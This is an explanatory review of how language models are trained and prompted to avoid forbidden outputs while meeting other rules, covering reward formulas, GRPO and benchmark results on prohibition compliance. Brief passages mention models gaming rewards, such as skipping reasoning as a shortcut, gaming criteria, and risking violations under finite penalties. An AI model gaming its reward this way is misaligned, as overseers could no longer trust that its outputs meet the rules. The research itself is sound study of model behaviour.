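# Training language models to avoid forbidden outputs while meeting many other constraints

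## What does it mean to train a model not to produce something?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Training it to avoid a forbidden output means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until some word, topic or format stops appearing in its answers. The hard part is keeping the model following every other instruction in the same request. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) lists the kinds of prohibition that businesses now write into their models' instructions: company policies, bans on leaking personal data, limits on tool use, and brand-safety rules. It also counts needless refusal as a failure, since a model that declined every question would break none of these rules but would not help its users.

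### From tokens to whole responses

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens; most are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A decoding procedure picks one token, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

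Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Standard training adjusts the parameters to make this product as large as possible for a fixed collection of texts (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*). A phrase that often follows a certain kind of question in those texts becomes a likely answer to that kind of question, whether or not somebody later wants to forbid it.

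The chance of a violation is the total probability of all the responses that contain the forbidden output, and it can be far larger than the chance at any single step. If a competitor's name had a 2 per cent chance of appearing at each of fifty points in a reply, about 64 per cent of replies would contain it.

The *prior* is the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs before the prohibition or the new training takes effect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the word in its statistical sense, to mean a starting distribution that new evidence updates. The party game Taboo, in which a player must describe a target word without using five related words printed on the card, gives some idea of how strongly a prior can favour a forbidden word. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested gemma-3-4b-it,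 a small open model from Google, on 194 Italian cards. When they left the forbidden words out of the prompt, only 34.0 per cent of the model's descriptions complied with the card.

### Three places to act

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. When Candussio and her co-authors listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word from the same root, compliance rose to 91.2 per cent. The effect depends on the model. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reached only 72.2 per cent with reasoning off, but 97.4 per cent with it on.

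A developer can also intervene at the decoding step, by setting the probability of banned tokens to zero and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one. On the Taboo cards this took the Google model to 98.5 per cent, and in almost all the remaining failures the model gave away the target word itself. This version of the ban covered every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden stem, so it removed some harmless words too. A telephone company that blocked the name of its competitor Orange in this way would also block the colour term, and the assistant could still describe the competitor without naming it. Blocking also leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Welleck and colleagues made this criticism of decoding fixes for repetitive text, which improve the output but leave the underlying model as poor as before.

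The remaining place to act is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase. Changing it changes the parameters, and through them the probabilities themselves. Korbak and colleagues point out that decoding and training can nevertheless aim at the same target. For a chatbot that must never curse, the ideal is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,b(y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior, $b(y)$ is 1 for a response free of curses and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ rescales the total to one. Cursing responses drop to zero and all others keep their relative probabilities. Throwing away each bad response and drawing again samples from exactly this distribution, at the cost of wasted computation. Training can only approximate it, because no setting of the parameters need match it.

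### A customer assistant with eight constraints

Take a telephone company whose customer assistant must obey eight rules in every reply:

1. address the customer by name;
2. state the monthly price of the plan under discussion;
3. mention the 14-day cancellation period;
4. link to the help page;
5. set out the next steps as a numbered list;
6. run to between 60 and 120 words;
7. close with the call centre's opening hours;
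8. never name a competitor.

Each rule is a *constraint*, one checkable condition on a response. The first seven are *requirements*, which call for something to appear or be done, and the eighth is a *prohibition*, which rules something out. An empty reply fails all seven requirements but satisfies the prohibition, so anyone testing a prohibition has to measure helpfulness too. The *constraint load*, written $k$, is the number of constraints that a single response must satisfy together. Here it is eight, which is ordinary. The test set in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts written by human experts. Its complex single requests carry 7.44 criteria on average, and its conversations that test obedience to a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) carry 9.81.

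A *verifier* decides whether a response meets a constraint. It may be a short program or another language model acting as judge. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keyword rules and a judge model to check matters such as style, after finding that the judge did particularly badly at checking keywords and lengths. The competitor rule doesn't fit neatly into either group. Code will find "Orange" in a reply, though it may also flag the colour, and recognising "the French network with the bright square logo" as a reference to the company takes a judge. Either way, the verifier's answer for constraint $i$ becomes a number $c_i$, which is 1 if the constraint is satisfied and 0 if it is violated.

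These checks give three rates. The *per-constraint rate* is the share of individual constraints satisfied, averaged over responses. The *all-pass rate* is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, and it tends to fall as the number of constraints grows. The *violation rate* is the share of responses that contain the forbidden output. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses "constraint-level accuracy" for the per-constraint rate and "instruction-level accuracy" for the all-pass rate.

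These figures can differ widely. If every reply breaks exactly one of eight rules, the per-constraint rate is 87.5 per cent and the all-pass rate is zero. The violation rate could be anywhere from zero, if every reply omits the help link, to 100 per cent, if every reply names a competitor. If a paper reports only the first two figures, readers learn very little about how often the model violates the prohibition.

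### Four ways to turn the checks into a reward

Most training of this kind needs a single number for each response, the reward. Let $c_k$ be the check on the prohibition and $c_1$ to $c_{k-1}$ the checks on the requirements. Four formulas cover most of what developers do:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$

$$R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{rate}} - \lambda\,(1 - c_k) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = c_k \cdot R_{\text{rate}}$$

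The product $R_{\text{all}}$ is 1 if every check passes and 0 if any check fails. "Conjunctive objective" is a descriptive label for training on this product, and searching for that phrase will miss most of the relevant work. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, call the reward "all-pass", and He and colleagues call it "all-or-nothing". *R2IF* (2026), on training models to call software tools, uses a "hard gate" that multiplies a format check by a correctness check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent recipe for training an open model, gives positive reward only when a response satisfies all its criteria. The prompts it uses for this include 14,000 synthetic ones with two to six constraints each.

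The mean $R_{\text{rate}}$ is the *pass-rate reward*. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains on it unchanged. Peng and colleagues use a coarser version that averages two scores, one for passing all the code-checked constraints and one for passing all the judged constraints. They mention multiplying the scores instead, which would make the reward conjunctive.

$R_{\text{pen}}$ subtracts a separate amount $\lambda$, the *penalty term*, when the model produces the forbidden output. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, subtracts 0.6 when a final response comes with no reasoning, because models might otherwise skip the reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety rules. The size of the penalty matters. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, describes a case where violations are rare and the action that risks one earns a high reward, so the best policy under a finite penalty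 is still to take the risk.

With $R_{\text{gate}}$, a response earns its ordinary reward only if it obeys the prohibition. *CARE* (2026) calls this a "veto reward" and uses it for rules against gaming the other criteria. The gate can also enforce requirements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) withholds the whole reward when a response fails an essential criterion, because in a plain weighted sum, doing well on optional criteria could make up for the failure.

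Suppose a customer asks whether anyone sells a cheaper plan. Reply A meets all seven requirements but names a competitor, Orange, that does. Reply B names no competitor but leaves out the cancellation period and the help link. If the ban on naming competitors counts as an eighth check, Reply A passes seven of the eight and Reply B passes six.

| Objective | Reply A | Reply B | Scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
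| Conjunctive | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Pass-rate | 0.875 | 0.75 | A |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | B |
| Reward only if the prohibition holds | 0 | 0.75 | B |

A reply that satisfied all eight rules would score 1 in every row, so the objectives differ only in how they score the imperfect replies that a model produces while it is learning. The pass-rate reward gives the higher score to reply A, which breaks the prohibition. The penalty reverses that order only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125, the value of one check; at 0.1, reply A still scores higher. The conjunctive reward gives both replies the same score, though the company presumably minds one failure much more than the other.

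### From rewards to probabilities

In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, a verifier or a judge scores them, and an update to the parameters makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the worse-scoring ones less so. The version most common in this literature is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several responses to one prompt (64 in the original work) and gives each an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of the group:

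$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. All the tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the correct price and the competitor's name in reply A become more likely or less likely together.

Suppose the group consists only of replies A and B. Under the pass-rate reward, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, so the update makes naming Orange *more* likely. The gated reward swaps the signs. Under the conjunctive reward, both replies score zero and have zero advantage, so the pair provides no training signal about either mistake. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, in a group of two they depend only on the order of the rewards, and $\lambda = 0.13$ and $\lambda = 5$ produce the same advantages. In larger groups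 with more varied scores, the size of the penalty does affect the advantages.

Left to itself, reward maximisation has a further defect. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal solution puts all probability on whichever responses score highest, so that an assistant could end up giving one perfect canned reply for ever. *KL regularisation* guards against this by charging the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. The training objective becomes

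$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities lie from the old, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The best possible solution has a simple form: each response's prior probability, multiplied by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and rescaled. With finite rewards and a $\beta$ above zero the multiplier is never zero, so this solution always leaves forbidden responses some probability, unlike the never-curse target. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the KL term as part of standard GRPO, but some recent recipes, among them *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave it out. Two papers that both report "GRPO" may therefore differ on how tightly training held the model to its prior.

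### Always forbidden, or forbidden only on instruction

Some outputs, such as a stranger's card number, are wrong in every context, and training can lower their probability everywhere without losing anything of value. The rule against naming competitors applies only in some deployments. The telephone company forbids the name "Orange", while a price-comparison site running on the same model needs it in half its answers. The telephone company wants the name to have a low probability *given a prompt that contains the rule*, with its probability under other prompts unchanged.

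For a conditional prohibition, then, a falling violation rate is weak evidence by itself, since a model that had forgotten the word would show the same fall. Li and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem, and competitors are one of the subjects it covers. Some of its queries would naturally draw out the forbidden content. Others reword these without the obvious cues, so that a model cannot pass by reacting to keywords. The rest are legitimate questions from the same business setting whose answers don't involve the forbidden content, and a model loses marks for refusing them. Of the 700 test items, 600 are meant to elicit a violation and 100 are legitimate questions. For 200 of the 600, the rule comes from a pool the model did not see in training.

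## Do prohibitions fail more often as the number of constraints grows?

Adding constraints to a prompt makes a fully correct response much less likely, but prohibitions are often among the last rules to fail. In one large test, models obeyed a ban on a single word in 98 per cent of responses when it was the only rule, and in 87 per cent when it was one of eight or more. Compliance with rules about the number of sentences or paragraphs fell far more. An experiment on long conversations reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that models obey prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but continue to meet requirements.

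Part of the disagreement comes from the word "load", which can mean the constraint load $k$, the length of the context between a rule and the point where the model has to apply it, or the difficulty of the task. When a customer of the telephone company sends a tenth message, the assistant still has eight rules to obey, but nine exchanges now separate those rules from its reply. A question about roaming charges in three countries is harder than one about opening hours, but the same eight rules apply to both.

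### What each extra constraint costs

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) varies the number of constraints while keeping the rest of the prompt simple. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, asks for a short piece of writing on a given topic under $k$ rules, with $k$ from 1 to 12. The rules come from 36 types, including forbidden words, exact word counts, tables, acrostics and small logic puzzles. A program checks each rule, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Vasileva tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, on about 4,500 prompts each.

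The per-constraint rate fell smoothly:

$$\text{per-constraint rate}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each additional rule cut the average success rate by about 8 per cent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to results from prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. With eight rules, models followed each rule 41 per cent of the time on average, but followed all eight in 5.7 per cent of responses. With twelve rules, they followed all of them in 1.4 per cent. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen models, satisfied every rule in fewer than half of its responses once prompts had seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

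Some of this collapse comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that satisfies each of eight rules 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated failures, gets all eight right in only 43 per cent of responses. Vasileva tested whether failures are unrelated by measuring their correlation in 601 pairs of rules, comparing only prompts with the same number of rules. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rules always fail together. The few strong correlations had a mechanical cause. For example, an acrostic and an exact sentence count correlated at 0.50 because a wrong number of sentences breaks both. If satisfying one rule made another harder to satisfy, their correlation would be negative, but only one pair fell below −0.05. On this evidence, knowing that a reply has met its seven requirements barely helps predict whether it has also obeyed the ban.

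Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that specific rules do not interfere with one another. But accumulation alone would leave the per-constraint success rate at 72 per cent however long the list grew, and it fell to 41 per cent. Longer lists did not contain harder rules, judged by how often models satisfied each rule alone. So each added rule makes the others a little harder to keep, even if no particular pair conflicts.

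Raising the average of 41 per cent to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 per cent, far below the 5.7 per cent that Vasileva observed. The average covers models that range from very weak to very strong, and a few strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

She tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer in a second pass raised the all-pass rate by 0 to 11.5 percentage points. Drawing five responses and counting a success if any passed raised the rate by at most 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50. The five responses were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. This is a problem for training methods such as GRPO, which learn only from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt.

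Some failures have causes other than the number of rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle only two rules before its all-pass rate dropped below half. Raising its output token limit, with no other change, increased that to four, presumably because some of its answers in the original runs had reached the limit.

### Words, digits and letters

The 36 rules include several prohibitions, and the results for these differed greatly. The table compares three of them with some requirements. The first column of figures gives the share of responses that satisfied the rule when it was the only one given, and the second gives the average share over all loads from 1 to 12 rules.

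| Rule in Vasileva's test | Type | Alone (%) | All loads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word | prohibition | 98 | 90 |
| No digits | prohibition | 99 | 83 |
| Forbidden letter | prohibition | 47 | 51 |
| Mandatory words | requirement | 98 | 80 |
| Bullet list of exact length | requirement | 99 | 67 |
| Exact number of sentences | requirement | 100 | 54 |
| Exact number of paragraphs | requirement | 100 | 40 |

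The rule forbidding a word held up best. With eight or more rules, it kept 89 per cent of its original success rate, so Vasileva calls it "immune" to load. But its violation rate rose about sixfold, from about 2 per cent to about 13 per cent, and that rate matters more to a company that wants a word never to appear.

The true increase may be smaller. Vasileva asked the models to put their final answers between tags, and when a model didn't, her program scored the whole output, including any reasoning. A model that reasons about a ban is likely to name the word it must avoid. This happened with forbidden letters. Of 5,267 failures on that rule, 210 came from the model restating the rule in words that contained the letter, and another 989 came from refusals whose explanations contained it.

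It is also unclear how hard the word ban was to follow. Vasileva does not list the banned words, and nobody measured how often the models would have used them without the rule. The Taboo cards banned close associates of the target word, which a small model often used when it wasn't told to avoid them. A model would avoid a word that has little to do with the topic close to 100 per cent of the time, with or without a ban.

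The way the benchmark combines rules also makes prohibitions easier to follow. Vasileva's program discards any combination that no text could satisfy, so the ban on digits never appears with a rule that calls for digits. As the list grows, the model has to divide its attention among more rules, but few of them make the forbidden output more likely. The telephone assistant has a harder task, because a customer who asks about cheaper plans elsewhere is inviting it to name a competitor.

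Models, by contrast, find it hard to avoid a forbidden letter even when that is the only rule. The benchmark bans one of the letters that rank fifth to fifteenth by frequency in English, which rules out much of the ordinary vocabulary. Adding rules barely changed the success rate, which was 47 per cent at $k=1$ and 45 per cent at eight or more.

Vasileva found that 70.6 per cent of the genuine letter violations fell in the first fifth of the response. She takes this to mean that the model fails at the start, and doesn't gradually lose control as the text goes on. But she recorded the position of the *first* violation, and a model with a constant chance of a violation at each word would also tend to have its first one early. The position also varied by model, with the typical first violation coming 1 per cent of the way through the response for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23 per cent for Gemini 3.1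 Pro.

A separate set of 444 prompts contained contradictory rules, to test which one the models would give up. When one rule banned digits and another called for them, the models kept the ban in 84 to 91 per cent of cases and almost never met the requirement. When a prompt banned a letter and also required words containing it, the models used the words in 73 to 100 per cent of cases and kept the ban in 7 per cent at most. Vasileva concludes from the digit results that prohibitions beat requirements, but the letter results don't fit that principle. The digit ban specifies an easy substitute, which is to write numbers as words, whereas a letter in a required word has no substitute.

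### Longer conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) kept the number of constraints at eight and varied the length of the conversation. Across 4,416 trials, twelve models worked as assistants to engineers investigating a fault in a web service. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed account of the incident, and a program checked that one reply against all eight rules. In one version of the experiment, descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools added about 10,000 tokens to the model's context.

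In the headline result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100 per cent. However, the falling figures measure compliance with only one rule, the ban on bullet points. Gamage published rates for each rule in four models. The table shows how three of them changed between turn 5 and turn 25 without the extra tools.

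| Rule in Gamage's test | Type | Mistral Large 3 (%) | Nemotron 120B (%) | Qwen 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | requirement | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | requirement | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an "AUDIT-OK" tag | requirement | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| No bullet points | prohibition | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
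| No code blocks | prohibition | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headers | prohibition | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | prohibition | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No "however" | prohibition | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decay in compliance comes from the ban on bullet points. The ban on code blocks also contributes, but substantially only in Mistral. Compliance with the bans on headers, first person and "however" never fell below 87 per cent in any of these models at any depth, with or without the extra tools.

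The claim about requirements is weaker still. Averaged over every depth and both versions of the experiment, Gamage's figures show Mistral satisfying 98 per cent of its requirements and 83 per cent of its prohibitions, as the paper's title would suggest. The other two models satisfied prohibitions more often than requirements. Nemotron satisfied 83 per cent of requirements and 89 per cent of prohibitions, and Qwen 77 and 83 per cent. Gamage reports a statistically significant difference between the two types of rule in all three models and counts each one as support for the claim. But the chi-squared statistic behind those results shows only that the two types differ, not which failed more often.

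The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 trials and broke no other rule. Gamage could not establish why it broke the rules so rarely, but suggests its training, its architecture or the way the server handles the policy text as possible causes. For the remaining eight models, the published figures show only how often a reply broke at least one of the eight rules, not which ones. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial from turn 5 onwards.

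Gamage attributes the decay to the policy file losing influence as more text follows it. Gamage also discusses a rival explanation, that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Requirements would then persist because each reply that begins with "STATUS:" leaves an example for the next reply to imitate. Prohibitions would decay because a reply that avoids bullet points leaves no comparable example, and a single slip leaves an example of the wrong behaviour.

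Gamage argues that copying can't fully explain why requirements persist, since compliance would then be high from turn 5. This isn't convincing, because examples take time to build up. Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements rose between turn 5 and turn 25, as copying would predict. Separating the two explanations would require giving the model an artificial history of perfect replies up to turn 25, an experiment Gamage leaves to future work.

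It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from length. Gamage replaced the cloud tools with slightly longer, neutral tool descriptions in two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral text reproduced 38 per cent of the tools' effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. But this comparison counted a failure on any rule, so it doesn't isolate prohibitions, and there are no published rates for each rule for either model. Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, though none of the experiment's three arms tests this.

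### Harder tasks

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether a demanding task makes models less likely to follow a formatting rule. Mittal took 90 prompts covering 15 types of rule from IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, then added a second task to each, such as a trivia question, school arithmetic or a news article to summarise. In three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the added task lowered compliance with the rules by up to 21 percentage points.

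Compliance fell mainly on requirements rather than prohibitions. When one arithmetic problem was added, DeepSeek's success rate at ending on a prescribed phrase fell by 50 percentage points, and Llama's success rate at answering in JSON, a structured data format, fell by the same amount. Compliance with a list of forbidden words didn't fall in any of the three models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and didn't fall in the other two. Each rule was tested on only 18 responses per model, so 11 points amounts to two responses, and only the broad pattern deserves much trust.

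Mittal suggests that models keep following a prohibition because every token gives them an occasion to apply it, whereas they can add a closing phrase only after generating hundreds of other tokens. This would also explain why, in Gamage's results, Qwen kept failing the requirement for a tag at the end of the reply but met the two others every time. But each token is also an occasion to violate the prohibition. The explanation therefore works for bans that are easy to keep at each step, but it explains little about bans on something the model is inclined to write.

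In a smaller experiment, with ten prompts per condition, Mittal also varied the number of rules. Going from one rule to five cut the all-pass rate from 99.0 to 47.5 per cent in o4-mini and from 100 to 83.3 per cent in Llama. Averaged over the different numbers of rules, o4-mini's all-pass rate fell from 86.8 per cent with no arithmetic problems to 69.1 per cent with three. The effects of extra rules and extra problems evidently add up, though these figures don't separate prohibitions from requirements.

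The effect of difficulty is hard to isolate in this design because an extra task also makes the prompt and the response longer. Five arithmetic problems also sometimes reduced compliance less than three did. Mittal reports that a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent in most conditions. However, the version with the reminder also dropped the original writing task, and with one arithmetic problem the replies were about half as long. With several rules, the reminder raised compliance by only about 2 to 6 points on average, and in some conditions it lowered compliance.

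### The habit behind the rule

None of the three kinds of load explains why one prohibition fails and another holds under identical conditions. A simple hypothesis is that the strength of the model's habit matters more than the form of the rule. Models often use bullet points when someone asks for a detailed incident report. "However" is seldom necessary, and a technical summary gives them little reason to write "I". If so, a ban should fail more often when the model is more likely to produce the forbidden output without it, and a requirement that goes against a habit should fail too.

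*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark that asks for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos, with between 1 and 20 rules drawn from a list of 21. Two of the rules are nearly opposite, since one requires certain keywords and the other forbids certain keywords. Prohibitions do not seem to be harder in themselves, because only four of the seven models followed the prohibition less often than the requirement. Mixtral, for example, satisfied the requirement 94 per cent of the time and the prohibition 75 per cent. The other three models followed the prohibition more often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied the requirement 94 per cent of the time and the prohibition 99.6 per cent.

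Every model struggled with the ban on superlatives, complying in only 66 to 79 per cent of responses. The rule forbids words such as "best" and "greatest", which are common in promotional writing, unless the text cites a source for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke it in 30 and 25 per cent of responses, though they almost never used a banned keyword. Another rule required positive language and banned words like "problem", "risk" and "failure". Advertisers avoid those words anyway, and all seven models complied in more than 99 per cent of responses.

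Success rates for requirements show the same spread across models. When told to organise the text into lists using only dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99 per cent of the time, Qwen3 8B 34 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7 per cent. All three received the same instruction, so the difference must come from what each model tends to do or how it interprets the instruction.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a superlative had support, while code checked the keywords. Purpura and colleagues also counted a response as compliant if it scored at least half marks on a rule, which could hide occasional slips. Compliance dropped in nearly all the models when prompts contained more than 15 rules, but the rates for individual rules combine prompts of every length, so they can't show whether longer lists reduced compliance with the ban on superlatives more than with the other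 rules.

Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the gap of 80 points or more between the bullet-point ban and the incident-number requirement, because the paper labels both rules "hard". But the labels are Gamage's own, and copying a fixed code into a report seems much easier than writing a long report without bullet points. The ban on first person is also labelled "hard", and compliance with it stayed above 90 per cent almost throughout.

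Habit doesn't fully explain these results. A fixed habit would produce a fixed violation rate, but Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73 to 20 per cent over twenty turns. Something must weaken the rule or strengthen the habit as the conversation grows, and the model's own earlier bullet points may do both. Habit doesn't explain Gemma's results either, unless Gemma happens to use fewer bullet points than the other models. None of these experiments compared positive and negative wordings of the same rule, such as "write in full paragraphs" and "never use bullet points", so the effect of phrasing remains untested.

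The main gap is that none of the four studies counted how often bullet points and superlatives appear when no rule forbids them. Models clearly seem prone to both, but without that baseline the strength of each habit is a guess, and it is too easy to decide after a prohibition fails that the habit must have been strong. Experiments that measure the probability of the forbidden output beforehand test the hypothesis more fairly.

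## Why is a likely output hard to forbid?

A likely output is hard to forbid because an instruction or a penalty has to counteract the probability that the output already has. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model told not to use a single word broke the ban in 5 per cent of its answers when it was unlikely to use the word anyway, and in 44 per cent when the word was the near-certain answer. Training has a similar problem, and under a common objective the necessary penalty can be easily calculated from the output's starting probability.

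### Measuring the probability before the ban

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how likely the forbidden word was on each prompt before adding the ban. The first version of the paper had several errors, including a faulty measure of this probability. Rana has since corrected the code and rerun every experiment, so summaries of the first version give outdated figures.

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, on 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) or "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). Rana wrote or collected 500 prompts of each of five types: idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenes. A judge model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the target word, and Rana kept the prompt only if the judge gave that word. Each prompt asked for exactly one English word. A second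 version of each prompt also named the target word and told the model not to use it. Rana sampled 16 answers to each of these second versions, 40,000 in all.

Rana's term for the starting probability is *semantic pressure*. It is the probability that the first word of the answer is the target word $X$ when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V(X)} P(t(v) \mid \text{context}) \cdot P(\text{end} \mid \text{context}, t(v))$$

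$V(X)$ contains the ways of writing the word, with or without capitals and a leading space, and $t(v)$ is the sequence of tokens that spells variant $v$. The second factor is the probability that the word ends after those tokens, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris".

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Violation rate with the ban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
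| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9 |

This supports the idea that the strength of the model's habit matters. But semantic pressure predicts averages much better than single cases. A logistic curve fits the five group averages closely ($R^2 = 0.93$), while the comparable measure of fit for single answers is only 0.165. A developer could use semantic pressure to estimate how often a class of prompts will fail, but not to predict which prompts will fail.

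### What the ban did to the probability

Rana also calculated $P_1$, the probability of the target word with the ban in place, and subtracted it from $P_0$. On 624 of the 2,500 prompts, the model still gave the forbidden word when it picked the most likely token at each step, and these prompts counted as failures. Among prompts with a semantic pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

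Some of that gap follows from the definition, as Rana acknowledges, since a prompt is unlikely to fail unless the word stays likely. The sizes of the falls are more informative. A fall of 0.90 leaves the word with an average probability of at most 0.10, and a fall of 0.19 leaves at least 0.61. On a given high-pressure prompt, the ban seems to have either nearly removed the word or left it as the most likely output.

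When semantic pressure was below 0.2, the banned word was already unlikely, so the ban could reduce its probability only slightly. The ban lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes but raised it by 0.41 on average in the 62 failures. These effects roughly cancel out across all 1,004 low-pressure prompts, so banning an unlikely word had almost no average benefit for this model. On a few prompts, the ban probably caused the model to use the word.

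### The last six layers

Each layer of the model adds to a running total at every position in the text. Attention contributes information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network contributes the result of processing the current position alone. A technique called the logit lens converts the running total after any layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any group of prompts. Successes and failures separated in the last six layers, 22 to 27. On high-pressure prompts without the ban, the word's probability at the last layer was 0.93 for prompts that would succeed with the ban and 0.94 for those that would fail. With the ban, it was 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures. These figures are higher than $P_1$, probably because the lens tracks only the first token of the target, which other words can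 share.

The feed-forward networks accounted for most of the difference. In layer 27 they added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's raw score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes.

Rana then tested causes with activation patching on 250 prompts. This meant running the model with the ban but replacing the running total at the answer position, after one chosen layer, with the total from the run without the ban. Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, the replacement raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 20 to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 result was inevitable, because only the conversion to probabilities follows that layer, so the replacement restores the answer the model gives without the ban.

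In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been promoting the word. This result depends on the sample, because the patching experiment gives extra weight to low-pressure failures, in which the ban raised the word's probability. Rana took 50 prompts from each pressure group, but 70 per cent of all failures came from the highest-pressure group, where the ban usually lowered the probability a little.

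### Why attention doesn't reveal which bans will fail

A popular explanation for broken bans is priming, meaning that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana looked for signs of priming by checking whether the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not". It did so in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so the pattern is a poor predictor of failure. A monitor that flagged every prompt with this pattern would flag about 2,300 of the 2,500, and 24 per cent of the flagged prompts would fail, compared with 25 per cent of all prompts.

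Attention weights show which earlier tokens a layer draws on, but not how the model uses that information. A model has to process the forbidden word to avoid it, so attention to that word is part of both obeying the ban and breaking it.

Comparing the word's probability with and without the ban works better. The ban raised that probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes, so priming occurs but explains only a minority of failures. In another 40 per cent of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining third, the ban made little difference. Rana suggests wordings that don't name the target, such as a ban on mentioning any city, but has not tested them.

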